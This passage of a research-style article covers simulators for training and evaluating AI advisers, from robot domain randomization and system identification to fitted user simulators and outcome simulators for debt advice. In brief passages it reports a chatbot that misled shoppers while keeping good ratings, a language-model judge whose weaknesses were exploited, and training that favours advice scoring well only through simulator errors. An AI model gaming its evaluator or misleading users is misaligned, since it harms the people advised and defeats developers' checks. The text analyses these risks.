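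Randomization also made the robot more cautious. Its top speed was 0.9 metres per second with randomization and 1.1 without. Some of the randomized policies tolerated delays of about 40 milliseconds between a command and the movement, but they were worse at carrying weight and recovering from pushes. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the extra tolerance was unnecessary. Similarly, an adviser trained on people who rarely follow through may learn to recommend only small, safe steps, even to someone who would carry out an ambitious plan.

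Varying one parameter did help when that parameter was a problem. When Xie and colleagues varied only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, the policy could handle a delay of 32 milliseconds instead of 17. They recommend varying only the parameters that matter, which requires some knowledge of the system. They studied a single robot and tested only one policy for each gait on the hardware, so other robots may need more randomization.

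### The conditions for a guarantee

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out when randomization is certain to succeed. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds that includes the real one. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward across the set. The policy's loss is how much less reward it earns in the real world than the best policy for that world would.

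Part of their argument considers M equally likely worlds and assumes that some policy loses at most C in each of them. The randomized policy has the best average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. But its losses may all fall in the real world, where it could then lose as much as M × C. With 20 worlds and C = 1, the guarantee is only that it loses no more than 20 there. Adding worlds that could never occur weakens the guarantee because it raises M.

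Chen and colleagues then show that a policy with memory can do well in the long run, because it can work out which world it is in. Over a task of H steps, its total loss grows roughly in proportion to √H, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This holds under three main conditions:

- The real world is in the set. If the set is infinite, there must be a reasonable chance of drawing a world close to the real one, and the policy must perform similarly in worlds that close together.
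- The policy can recover from its mistakes, meaning that it can get from any situation to any other in a limited number of steps.
- The task is long enough for the policy to learn from what happens and use what it has learned.

Without the second condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst possible rate. Much advice fails this condition, because a person who resigns or sells a house often can't reverse the decision. Much of it also fails the third, because the adviser speaks to the person once and never hears what happened. An adviser that checks every week how a repayment plan is going comes closer to meeting both conditions.

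### Two plans for someone in debt

A simple example shows what randomization can and can't do for a single piece of advice. Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two repayment plans. Plan A is strict. It is worth 10 to the person if they follow it and −6 if they don't, because they will have given up other options. Plan B is gentler, and is worth 4 if they follow it and 0 if they don't. If q is the probability that the person follows the plan, the expected values are

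A: 10q − 6(1 − q) = 16q − 6

B: 4q

A is better when q is above 0.5, B is better when q is below 0.5, and they are equal at 0.5. Suppose the true probability is 0.3, but the developer doesn't know this and has a cooperative simulator in which it is 0.9.

| Probability that the person follows the plan | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, the cooperative simulator | 8.4 | 3.6 | A |
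| Average over 0.2 to 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | A |
| 0.2, the worst case for both plans | −2.8 | 0.8 | B |
| 0.3, the real world | −1.2 | 1.2 | B |

Averaging over the range narrows A's lead from 4.8 to 0.6 but still picks the wrong plan, even though the range includes the true value. Each plan's expected value changes linearly with q, so averaging over the range gives the same answer as one simulator with q = 0.55. The result also depends on where the developer happened to end the range. If it ran from 0 to 0.9, the averages would be 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so B would win.

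Judging each plan by its worst case picks the right plan here, but it would also pick B if the true probability were 0.8. The person would then get 3.2 instead of 6.8. The same excess of caution slowed down the walking robot.

Reporting how the answer changes across the range is more useful. A is better in 57% of the range and B in the other 43%, with the switch at 0.5. The developer then knows that the choice depends on whether people like this one follow strict plans more than half the time, and can try to find out.

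The adviser can also ask questions. If a few questions about earlier repayment plans revealed q exactly, the adviser could recommend A when q is above 0.5 and B otherwise, and its average over the same range would be about 3.6 instead of 2.8. Real questions would reveal less, but variation in training could still improve an adviser by teaching it to find out what kind of person it is talking to before it recommends anything. It would have no reason to learn this in a simulator where everyone follows the plan.

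### Agents that use unreliable tools

The most direct test of domain randomization on language models used agents that call software tools, such as a weather service or a search function. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, each imitating a problem that software developers have reported or earlier studies have documented. (This is a different group from the one that compared simulated customers with people.) The researchers tested 21 models, mostly small open ones and all weaker than today's best agents.

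| What the researchers altered | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A typing error in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Choice of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Information about the tools | A misleading description, or a rival tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |
| What happens after a call | The tool returns an error, and the agent has to try again | About 30 points |

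Larger models were not reliably more robust. Misleading information lowered one model family's score by 42.9 points at 8 billion parameters and by 50.9 points at 32 billion.

In the benchmark, agents often chose a tool because its name suggested that it was cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost. A developer who tests an adviser by adding typing errors and rewording the questions, but never changes the product names, could miss the same fault. The adviser may seem robust and still recommend an expensive loan because the lender calls it a "saver" loan.

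The researchers also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on altered tasks and compared it with the same model trained on clean ones. The altered tasks covered the first three kinds of alteration. Training on them reduced the loss from misleading information from 45.0 to 33.1 points, or about 26%. It also reduced the loss from errors after a call, which the training had left out, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, or about 27%. Accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same. The training did not help when a second tool was competing with the right one.

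The model did better on errors because it gave up less often. After an error, it stopped without making another call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the model trained on clean tasks, but it also made more wrong calls (about 462, compared with 428). The benchmark gives full credit to a model that tries again with the correct call. Persistence may be less useful in advice, since someone whose bank has refused a loan doesn't always benefit from applying again.

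Another comparison suggests that training on some kinds of variation helps a little with others. Training that covered only wording and the choice of tools raised accuracy on tasks with misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. An equally large training set that also included misleading information raised it to 30.3%, so the first gain was a bit more than a third of the second. A developer can therefore hope for only limited protection against difficulties that nobody thought to simulate.

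### Irrelevant details in text worlds

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, varied only details irrelevant to the task. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in one text world at a time and tested it in others. Such training usually makes a model better in the world it trained in and worse elsewhere. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details to the description of the scene, such as a blue wall or a monitor showing a random shopping page.

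The table shows the average success rate in the three worlds where the model had no reinforcement learning. Before these runs, the model had trained on examples from every world except Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

| Trained in | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
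| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Irrelevant text reduced the damage from narrow training, and almost eliminated it in WebShop, but the model never did better elsewhere than it had before that training. The gains in the other two rows are just over one percentage point. Adding such details to simulated advice would be easy and might stop an adviser from relying on habits of the simulator's prose, but it would not correct a simulator that is wrong about how often people carry out a plan.

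### Customers who are harder to please

Simulated customers are a closer comparison for advice. Developers often vary them by giving the language model a persona, such as an impatient commuter or a forgetful pensioner. Earlier personas written by hand have had mixed results, as with the persona prompt that made simulated customers less realistic overall. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method for developing personas from records of real conversations. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas, and the method favours versions whose simulated customers behave more like real people.

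Two scores guide the search. The first is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a conversation is human, based on 19 features such as message length and how often the customer pushes back. The second, coverage, compares a group of simulated conversations with a collection of human ones. It is high when most people have a close simulated counterpart and most simulated customers have a close human one. Groups of real people score well below 1 because a small group can't represent everyone.

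| Source of the users | Coverage, retail service | Coverage, programming help | Coverage, general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Default simulator | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Ten personas written in response to one prompt | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Personas from the search | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Asking a language model for ten different personas barely improved coverage in two of the three settings and reduced it in the third. The personas may look varied to a developer, but the resulting conversations still miss most of the ways people behave. The search did much better, although coverage was one of the scores it was designed to raise. A blind test offers more independent support for the search. Sixteen people judged who had written the customer's messages and chose "human" for 80.4% of the conversations with personas from the search, 80.0% of those with real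 customers and 46.5% of those with the default simulator.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of an agent on the same number of successful conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the default simulator, while the other also learned from conversations with the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the copy trained with the new personas completed 36.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other copy. It also took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% compared with 18.6%).

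This is the best evidence so far that varied simulated people can produce an assistant that works better with real people, but it is not strong. If the chats were split evenly between the agents, the difference in completed tasks is slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The difference in unwanted actions is nearly twice its standard error. The second agent also did better with simulated customers who were sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused, with a relative gain of 17% in retail.

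The personas change how customers talk and how readily they give information, but not the customer's goal or the shop's rules, so they mainly address the perception gap. An outcome simulator would also have to vary what people do after the conversation and how the rest of the world responds, and no comparable records of these exist to guide a search.

### A changed prompt changes more than one fact

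An engineer can change the friction in a robot simulator without changing the weight of the block, but a developer who changes one sentence in a prompt can't be sure that everything else stays the same. George Gui and Olivier Toubia point out that in experiments on simulated people, changing the prompt can lead the language model to alter facts that aren't in the prompt. For example, if a developer adds that a person rarely follows plans, the model may also portray that person as poorer, more isolated or in worse health, and write a harsher year for them whichever plan they choose.

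This can reverse a judgement. In the repayment example with q at 0.6, plan A is worth 3.6 and plan B 2.4, so A is better. But if describing the person as somewhat unreliable also makes the model simulate them as having no savings, failing at plan A might mean a loss of 10 instead of 6. Plan A's value would then drop to 2.0, and B would look better. The developer would attribute the change to the person's unreliability, although the simulated lack of savings caused it, and the real person may well have savings.

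The problem is most serious when the developer wants to know what difference one factor makes. It matters less when estimating how advice works across a population, because unreliable payers may really have less money on average. Meeden's robots transferred better when the simulated sensor errors had the same correlations as real ones. But the correlations in a language model's accounts come from its training data, and nobody has checked them against the people who will receive the advice.

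Using several language models doesn't remove the problem if they share an error, as most of the general-purpose customer simulators did when they made an agent look better than it was. Suppose five models simulate people who follow plans between 80% and 95% of the time. All five would recommend plan A, but their agreement wouldn't be evidence about the real rate, which is 30%. A range taken from different models' assumptions can exclude the real rate just as easily as one that a developer chose by hand.

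### Taking the important facts out of the model's hands

The most practical remedy is to state the important facts explicitly. A developer can list the person's savings, income, debts, deadlines and available help, and keep that list the same in every simulated version except for the one fact under study. A program, not the language model, can then decide at random whether the person follows the plan, so the developer knows exactly how often the simulated people follow through. The model receives the result as a fact, for instance that the person missed the third payment, and writes only what happens next. RLHS did something similar with its hidden table of product features.

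It also helps if the two accounts share as much as possible. The model can write the person's history once, up to the moment when the plan succeeds or fails, and then continue it in two ways, so differences in the earlier part can't affect the comparison.

Neither remedy is complete, because no list covers everything about a person's life, and the model will fill in whatever the list omits. A long list may also distort the account by making the model overemphasise details that the real person would hardly think about. The developer can check for hidden changes by asking, after each simulation, about facts that should have stayed the same. If simulated people who miss payments also have fewer friends, the prompt has changed more than the developer intended.

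Even rough data can help a great deal in choosing the ranges. Suppose a debt counselling service knows from its records that between 25% and 40% of clients like this one keep to a strict plan. Over that range, the average value is −0.8 for plan A and 1.3 for plan B, and B is better at every point. The average and the worst case now both favour plan B, which is the right choice at the true rate of 30%.

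## Can a language-model simulator be fitted to real data?

A debt counselling service that knows how many of its clients keep to a strict plan can narrow one range in a simulator. Roboticists narrow many ranges at once by system identification. They record what a real system does, search for the simulator settings that best reproduce the recordings, and then test the fitted simulator on recordings they did not use. Developers can also fit a language model to records by training it further on them, and they have already used one user simulator fitted this way to produce an assistant that real people preferred. But the records that developers have in large numbers show what people type in a conversation, and very little of what happened to them afterwards.

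### Settings that reproduce a recording

The simplest way to fit a simulator is to find one best value for each setting. SIMPLER, for example, chose the stiffness and damping with the lowest replay error. Testing on fresh recordings matters because a simulator with enough adjustable settings can match almost any data it was fitted to.

A single best value hides how uncertain the fit is. *Physical AI* therefore writes system identification as a problem in probability:

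p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) p(ξ)

Here ξ stands for the simulator's settings and D for the real recordings. The term p(ξ) is how plausible the settings were beforehand, judging by the manufacturer's data sheet, for example, and p(D | ξ) is how probable the recordings would be if those settings were right. The product gives a probability for every combination of settings. In the earlier example of a block that resists a push, a heavy, smooth block and a light, rough one both get a high probability, while a heavy, rough block gets a low one because it would have resisted more than the real one did.

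*BayesSim* (2019) describes a method for estimating this distribution when engineers can run the simulator but have no formula for p(D | ξ). Engineers then use the distribution to set the ranges for domain randomization. In the paper's tests, this worked better than uniform ranges, in which every value is equally likely.

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) makes fitting part of training. Its method, SimOpt, starts with a rough distribution over the settings and repeats four steps:

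1. Train a policy across simulated versions drawn from the distribution.
2. Run the policy on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in many simulated versions and measure how far each one departs from the real recording.
4. Shift the distribution towards the versions that came closest, but only by a limited amount.

The limit keeps the new simulator versions close to those the policy has trained in. Because SimOpt records how each new policy behaves, the fit also covers situations that earlier policies never reached. Robots trained with SimOpt learned to open a drawer and to swing a peg into a hole.

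### Corrections for what the equations leave out

Fitting can't help if the simulator lacks the relevant part. No value of friction or mass will reproduce a twisting cable in a simulator without cables. In such cases engineers may train a neural network to correct the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish networks that change the simulator's output (the predicted next state) from networks that change its input (the command). A related technique replaces the simulated motor with a network trained on measurements to predict how much force the real motor delivers after a given command.

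Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, corrected the input for a humanoid robot, the 1.35-metre Unitree G1. They first trained policies in simulation to copy athletic movements from videos of people. They ran these policies on the real robot, recorded its movements with cameras and sensors, and trained a network Δ to adjust each command inside the simulator so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had:

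s(t+1) = f_sim( s(t), a(t) + Δ(s(t), a(t)) )

The robot's state at step t is s(t), the command is a(t), and f_sim is the original simulator. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the learned correction Δ weakens the commands, so the simulated robot fails to jump just as the real one does. The researchers retrained the policies in the corrected simulator and ran them on the real robot without Δ.

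The comparison with ordinary system identification used a second simulator in place of reality. After one second of replaying recorded commands, the robot's position was off by 80.8 mm with no correction, 77.6 mm with settings fitted by system identification, and 37.9 mm with Δ. After a quarter of a second, all three errors were between 19 and 20 mm, so a short replay would have shown almost no difference between the methods. This is a reason to be wary of tests that check only the first week of an outcome simulator's predictions.

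On the real robot, the correction reduced the average error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration that the researchers had not used to train Δ. They compared these results only with the uncorrected policy, so they did not show that Δ beats ordinary system identification on a real robot. The data were also hard to collect, because the movements overheated the motors and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, so the researchers made 100 and corrected only the ankles, whose mechanism is especially hard to model.

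A learned correction can also fit the recordings for the wrong reason, for example by absorbing a sensor's calibration error. *Physical AI* recommends testing the correction at speeds and loads outside the fitting data, where one that fits for the wrong reason tends to fail.

### Two explanations for the same success rate

More recordings don't help if they are all of the wrong kind. Engineers learn little about sliding friction from a grasp that never slips, and different combinations of motor strength and payload can produce nearly the same movement. A setting is identifiable if the data can separate its true value from the alternatives. Engineers make settings identifiable by running special experiments, such as reversing direction quickly to measure how the motors respond, or lifting a known load to measure inertia.

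Advice has the same problem. Suppose that 30% of the people who receive a certain debt plan clear their debts, and that nobody clears them without following the plan. The success rate is then the share of people who follow the plan multiplied by the share of followers for whom it works. At least two explanations fit:

| | Follow-through | Effectiveness | Success now | Success if 90% followed | Success if the plan always worked |
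|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan often fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Few people follow it | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In the first case, the adviser should look for a better plan. In the second, the plan is already perfect, and the adviser should make it easier to follow. Ten thousand more success rates would not show which case is true, because both predict a rate of 0.3.

Recording who followed the plan helps, but it doesn't show what would happen if more people did. Those who follow it unprompted may have steadier incomes, and the plan may work less well for everyone else. To find out, the service has to change how many people follow the plan. For example, it could set up automatic payments for a randomly chosen group, so that about 90% keep to it. If 45% then clear their debts, the first explanation is right, and if 90% do, the second is.

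The size of the change matters too. If automatic payments only raised follow-through by half, it would go from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first case and from 0.3 to 0.45 in the second. The success rate would be 0.45 in both, so the experiment could not distinguish the two cases unless the service had also counted who followed the advice.

This is harder with a language model because it has no separate setting for follow-through. How often its simulated people keep to plans depends on billions of numerical weights. Training it further on success rates alone could bring its simulated success rate to 0.3 but leave the split between the two causes as the original training set it.

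### Simulated users fitted to real conversations

Fine-tuning, or further training, is the closest equivalent of system identification for a language model. Developers adjust the weights until the model gives a high probability to real records. This made small models much better simulators of text games. In the closest test with people, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant trained with a fitted user simulator does better with real users.

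The two kinds of simulator were made from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. The role-playing simulator was the general model with an instruction to act as a user. The fine-tuned simulator was trained further on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assistant then practised in simulated conversations of up to five turns, and two language models judged how well it had served the user. The assistants in the main experiments all started as the same 3-billion-parameter model and differed only in which simulator they practised with.

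For the human test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. "Untrained" in the table means the assistant was not trained with any simulator.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
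| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practice with the fine-tuned simulator had a modest but clear benefit for real people, while practice with the role-playing one had no detectable benefit. However, participants chose as soon as they had read the replies, so their choices are instant ratings. Such ratings can miss harm. In the RLHS shopping study, the two chatbots had almost the same instant ratings although one misled its customers far more often. The experiment therefore shows that fitting a user simulator can make people like an assistant's replies more, but not whether they end up better off for using them.

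Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator. They measured the results on WildBench, in which language models judge replies to 1,024 real conversations. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's first message raised the win rate to 59.9%. Giving the simulator a random persona, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant 68.4% of the time. Its advantage may have been larger on WildBench than in the human study partly because WildBench also draws on WildChat, though on conversations held back from the training data.

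Using a bigger model did not help role-playing simulators. With persona simulators built on the newer Qwen3, the win rate was 60.0% at 14 billion parameters and 63.3% at 32 billion, neither significantly different from the original 61.3%. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger general model writes more fluently without becoming more like a human user, but that a larger model learns more from the same human records when fine-tuned.

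The type of task also mattered. The fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant's score by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing compared with the plain role-playing simulator, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Mathematics and coding problems usually have a correct answer, which a small model either can or can't find. Much personal advice is closer to editing, because the adviser has to find out over several turns what the person wants.

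### A second simulator as a test

Suh and colleagues then had each assistant talk to simulators it had not trained with. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
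|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, never used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the plain role-player. A developer who used only that test would have seen a 20-point gain from role-playing and no reason to prefer the fine-tuned simulator. The second fine-tuned simulator separates the assistants by almost 10 points, and it ranks the two that were in the human study in the same order as real people did.

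Holding one simulator back for testing is therefore a useful check before a study with people, and it takes little effort. It works only if the held-back simulator has different faults. The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on later conversations with other assistants, but these came from the same collection as the first simulator's, so the two may share errors.

Suh and colleagues worry mainly that the simulator may not stay realistic as the assistant changes. Users in WildChat were responding to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If training produces an assistant that asks probing questions, the simulator's data will include few examples of how people answer them. SimOpt deals with this problem by collecting new real data in every round. Suh and colleagues did not do this, but they list retraining the simulator as a possible remedy.

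### Adding the reasons behind the messages

Conversation logs show what users typed but usually not why. To fill this gap, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, and then on ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people report why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they rewarded the simulator for showing 13 kinds of difficult behaviour in the right places, such as judging by criteria it has not mentioned, gradually changing its demands, or not answering a request for clarification.

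MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100 for behavioural fidelity on RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones. The best general model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. The two differed most in how and how quickly information comes out over the conversation. They hardly differed in keeping to a persona, which several models already do almost perfectly.

Phan and colleagues also report that an agent running GPT-5.5 solved 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, and between 82.4% and 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. With simulators trained to imitate users, including MIMESIS, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. The size of the gap of about 20 points for the untrained simulators is uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues had found exactly 63.6% with real users and the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If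 Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the better agent rather than from easier customers.

Phan and colleagues then trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the simulated user, and tested them in eight environments with nine simulated users that none of the agents had encountered. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10, and those trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54. The MIMESIS-trained agents scored higher with all nine users, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. When a coaching model also turned the simulated user's private thoughts into notes for the agent, the average rose to 31.09. The test covered more simulators than Suh's, but no real people took part. MIMESIS also invents the private thoughts, although it learned from real ones, and nobody can check whether a particular simulated customer's reasons are those a real customer would have had.

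### What should count as a match?

System identification needs a measure of how far a simulation departs from reality. Engineers can measure errors in position in millimetres. For text, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares three measures, in experiments where an agent learns to predict the results of its actions. The agent first tries some tasks, and the program stores each action with the message that followed. The agent is then rewarded for predicting these messages well, before any training that rewards it for completing the tasks.

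The paper's proposed method uses a separate model to convert the predicted and the real message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. The alternatives were to train the agent to reproduce the exact message, or to have a language model score the prediction from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the agent completed tasks after training in ALFWorld, the household text game, and in τ² Bench, a customer-service test. The agents were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

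| What the training rewarded | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| The exact words of the next message | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| A language model's graded judgement | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Closeness in meaning | 32.6% | 38.8% |

Copying exact words had worked very well for separate simulators of text games, but here the same model also had to act, and copying made it worse at acting. The language-model judge sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited its weaknesses. Closeness in meaning was the only measure that helped in both tests. It still helped after ordinary reinforcement learning on task success, raising the final results from 81.0% to 87.9% in one test and from 38.0% to 43.7% in the other. In τ² Bench, though, another language model plays the customer, so the "real" messages there were partly simulated too.

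Similarity in meaning could be a poor way to compare outcomes. Two accounts may share nearly all their words and most of their meaning, even though the bank agrees to a smaller payment in one and refuses in the other. A developer fitting an outcome simulator would have to compare specific facts separately, such as whether the bank agreed, how much the person still owes and whether they kept their home.

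### One fact about a person, in a new situation

A developer can fit the prompt's description of a person to real data instead of changing the model's weights. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested whether such descriptions still help when the rules change. An outcome simulator needs descriptions that do this, because an adviser may suggest something new.

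The researchers used experiments in which people played for money. In the public-goods games, players decided how much to put into a shared pot. In the bargaining games, they traded chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In the money-request games, they asked for a sum and could earn a bonus depending on the other player's request. A language model read the records of earlier players and scored them from 0 to 10 on features taken from the research literature, but only where a record contained direct evidence. The researchers then searched for the features that made simulated games most like real ones, and they tested those features on new players under new rules.

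In the table, 0 is the score of a guess that uses no information about the players, and 100 is the agreement expected between two groups of real people.

| Game | No profile | Best general-purpose personas | All features | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 77.5 |
| Money request | 12.2 | 37.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 |

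Giving the simulator one well-chosen feature worked at least as well as giving it all of them. For public goods, that feature was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. Some features that seem just as relevant, such as a tendency to make promises, made the simulation worse. The ranking of features by usefulness was largely the same in the earlier and new experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for public goods. So a developer can use old records to find out which facts about a person are worth giving to a simulator.

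The profiles were not safe to reuse in a different kind of game. The best profile for the money-request game lowered the public-goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. A profile that helps simulate people with debts could likewise make a simulator worse at predicting how those people would respond to career advice.

The scores above for the money-request games compare the overall spread of requests within groups of similar games. When Na and colleagues checked the requests under each payoff rule separately, the simulator did better without a profile than with one. With a profile, it produced the right mixture of requests but matched them to the wrong payoff rules. This is a problem for judging advice, because someone choosing between two pieces of advice needs to know how people respond to each, and a simulator could reproduce the overall distribution of outcomes without predicting that.

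### A simulator that the language model writes as code

Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, gave the language model a different job. It writes the simulator as an ordinary computer program, and a separate method fits the program's numbers to data. The process has three steps, which repeat:

1. The language model reads a description of the system and writes code for its parts, such as patients arriving, occupying beds and leaving.
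2. A search procedure runs the program many times and adjusts its numerical parameters, such as the length of a hospital stay, until its output resembles the recorded data.
3. The system describes the remaining errors in words, for example that the program overestimates bed use at weekends, and the language model revises the code.

Holt and colleagues tested the method on an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital. The table shows the distance between simulated and true results, so lower is better.

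| Method | Epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on the data (a transformer) | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| Language model's first program, not fitted | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| First program, fitted once | 0.47 | 9.89 | 103 |
| Repeated rewriting, fitted by evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| Repeated rewriting, fitted by probabilistic inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

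The language model's first program was already better than the neural network in two of the three systems. Fitting the program's numbers helped greatly with the epidemic but not at all with the hospital, where only rewriting combined with probabilistic inference reduced the error. The supply-chain figures vary so much between runs that the differences among the versions of G-Sim mean little.

Because the program has named parameters, a user can change one and leave the others alone. The epidemic data contained no lockdowns, but when Holt and colleagues simulated one by lowering the infection rate for a limited time, the program correctly predicted the later, smaller peak. They also used the hospital program to choose when to start a lockdown and how many beds to add. The resulting policy, a lockdown from day 15 and 2,500 extra beds, cost about 12% more than the best one, which started the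 lockdown on day 10 and added the same number of beds.

The "reality" in all three tests was a simulator that the researchers had built by hand, so a short program could always represent the true system. The probabilistic fit also assumes that the code has the right structure. Its uncertainty estimate covers the numbers in the code but not the possibility that a part is missing, as the damper was in the simulated kitchen drawers.

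For advice about debt, such a program might contain income, rent, arrears, the chance of a missed payment and the rule for when a landlord starts an eviction. Follow-through would again be a number that a developer can look up, fit and change, and the automatic-payment experiment would give a value for it. The fitted program could then determine what happens, and a language model could write the account of it. But the program would leave out a brother who lends the client money, or a marriage that breaks up over the strict budget, unless someone had included them. The economic model used to judge GPT-5.2's financial advice has the same limits. The method suits advice whose main consequences are countable, such as money, waiting times and eligibility for benefits, much better than advice about whether to forgive a friend.

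### Plenty of conversations, few outcomes

The successes with simulated users relied on large collections of human behaviour, and companies that run chatbots have far larger ones. A simulator fitted to chat logs can learn how people describe a problem, what they leave out and how they react to a reply. But a log normally ends when the person closes the window, so the simulator doesn't learn what happens to them over the next month.

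Some users report what happened, but those who gave up on the plan are probably missing, as they are in follow-up surveys. Robotics has a comparable problem with simulators that learn from video. *Physical AI* notes that a model that learns from successful demonstrations is trained on few failures, so it tends to predict that actions succeed. Researchers can correct this by letting robots play unsupervised and recording their slips and collisions. The equivalent for advice would be to follow up with everyone who received it, including those who ignored it.

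Where real outcomes exist, fitting a simulator to even a small number of them may be worthwhile. *Physical AI* describes a robotics experiment in which researchers used real trials to improve a video-based simulator, then trained the policy on what the simulator generated. This raised success by 11.6% compared with training the policy directly on the successful real trials. No one has shown a similar gain for simulators that judge advice.

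However, an outcome used to fit the simulator can't also be used to test it, so a developer who has followed up 300 people might fit the simulator on 200 and test it on the other 100. A test that small would detect a badly wrong simulator but not a slightly wrong one.

The other constraint is time, because each round of SimOpt needs real results from the current policy. A robot can produce those in an afternoon, but if the outcome of advice takes a year to appear, five rounds take five years. By then the company will have replaced the adviser several times, and the rents, interest rates and benefit rules in the first year's records will be out of date.

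## Is a simulator that ranks advice correctly also safe to train on?

A simulator that ranks advice correctly is not necessarily safe to train on. To rank five finished advisers, a developer needs the simulator to be right about those five. But when an adviser is trained on simulated outcomes, the simulator scores thousands of slightly different advisers. Training keeps whatever raises the score, including changes that raise it only because the simulator is wrong.

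### Ranking, estimating and training

The simulated score of an adviser π is its real score plus an error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

| Use of the simulator | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ranking a few fixed advisers | Their errors differ by less than their real scores do |
| Estimating how good one adviser is | The error is small, or paired trials reveal its size |
| Training an adviser | No adviser that training can reach has an error large enough to put it ahead of a better one |

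A simulator that overrates every adviser by the same amount gives bad estimates, but it can still be used to rank advisers and train them. Training is more demanding than ranking because the simulator has to compare far more advisers correctly, and most of them don't exist yet when the developer checks the simulator.

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning papers don't always state whether they aim to solve a simulator or use it as a stand-in for the real world. In a chess program, the simulator is the game itself, so any trick that wins is a good move. An outcome simulator is a stand-in for the real world, so advice that works only in simulation may harm the person who takes it.

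### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose several advisers each help 60% of real people. The simulator's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ = 0.05, and the developer picks the adviser with the highest score.

| Number of advisers | Average error of the winner | Winner's apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 68% |
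| 100 | 2.51σ | 73% |
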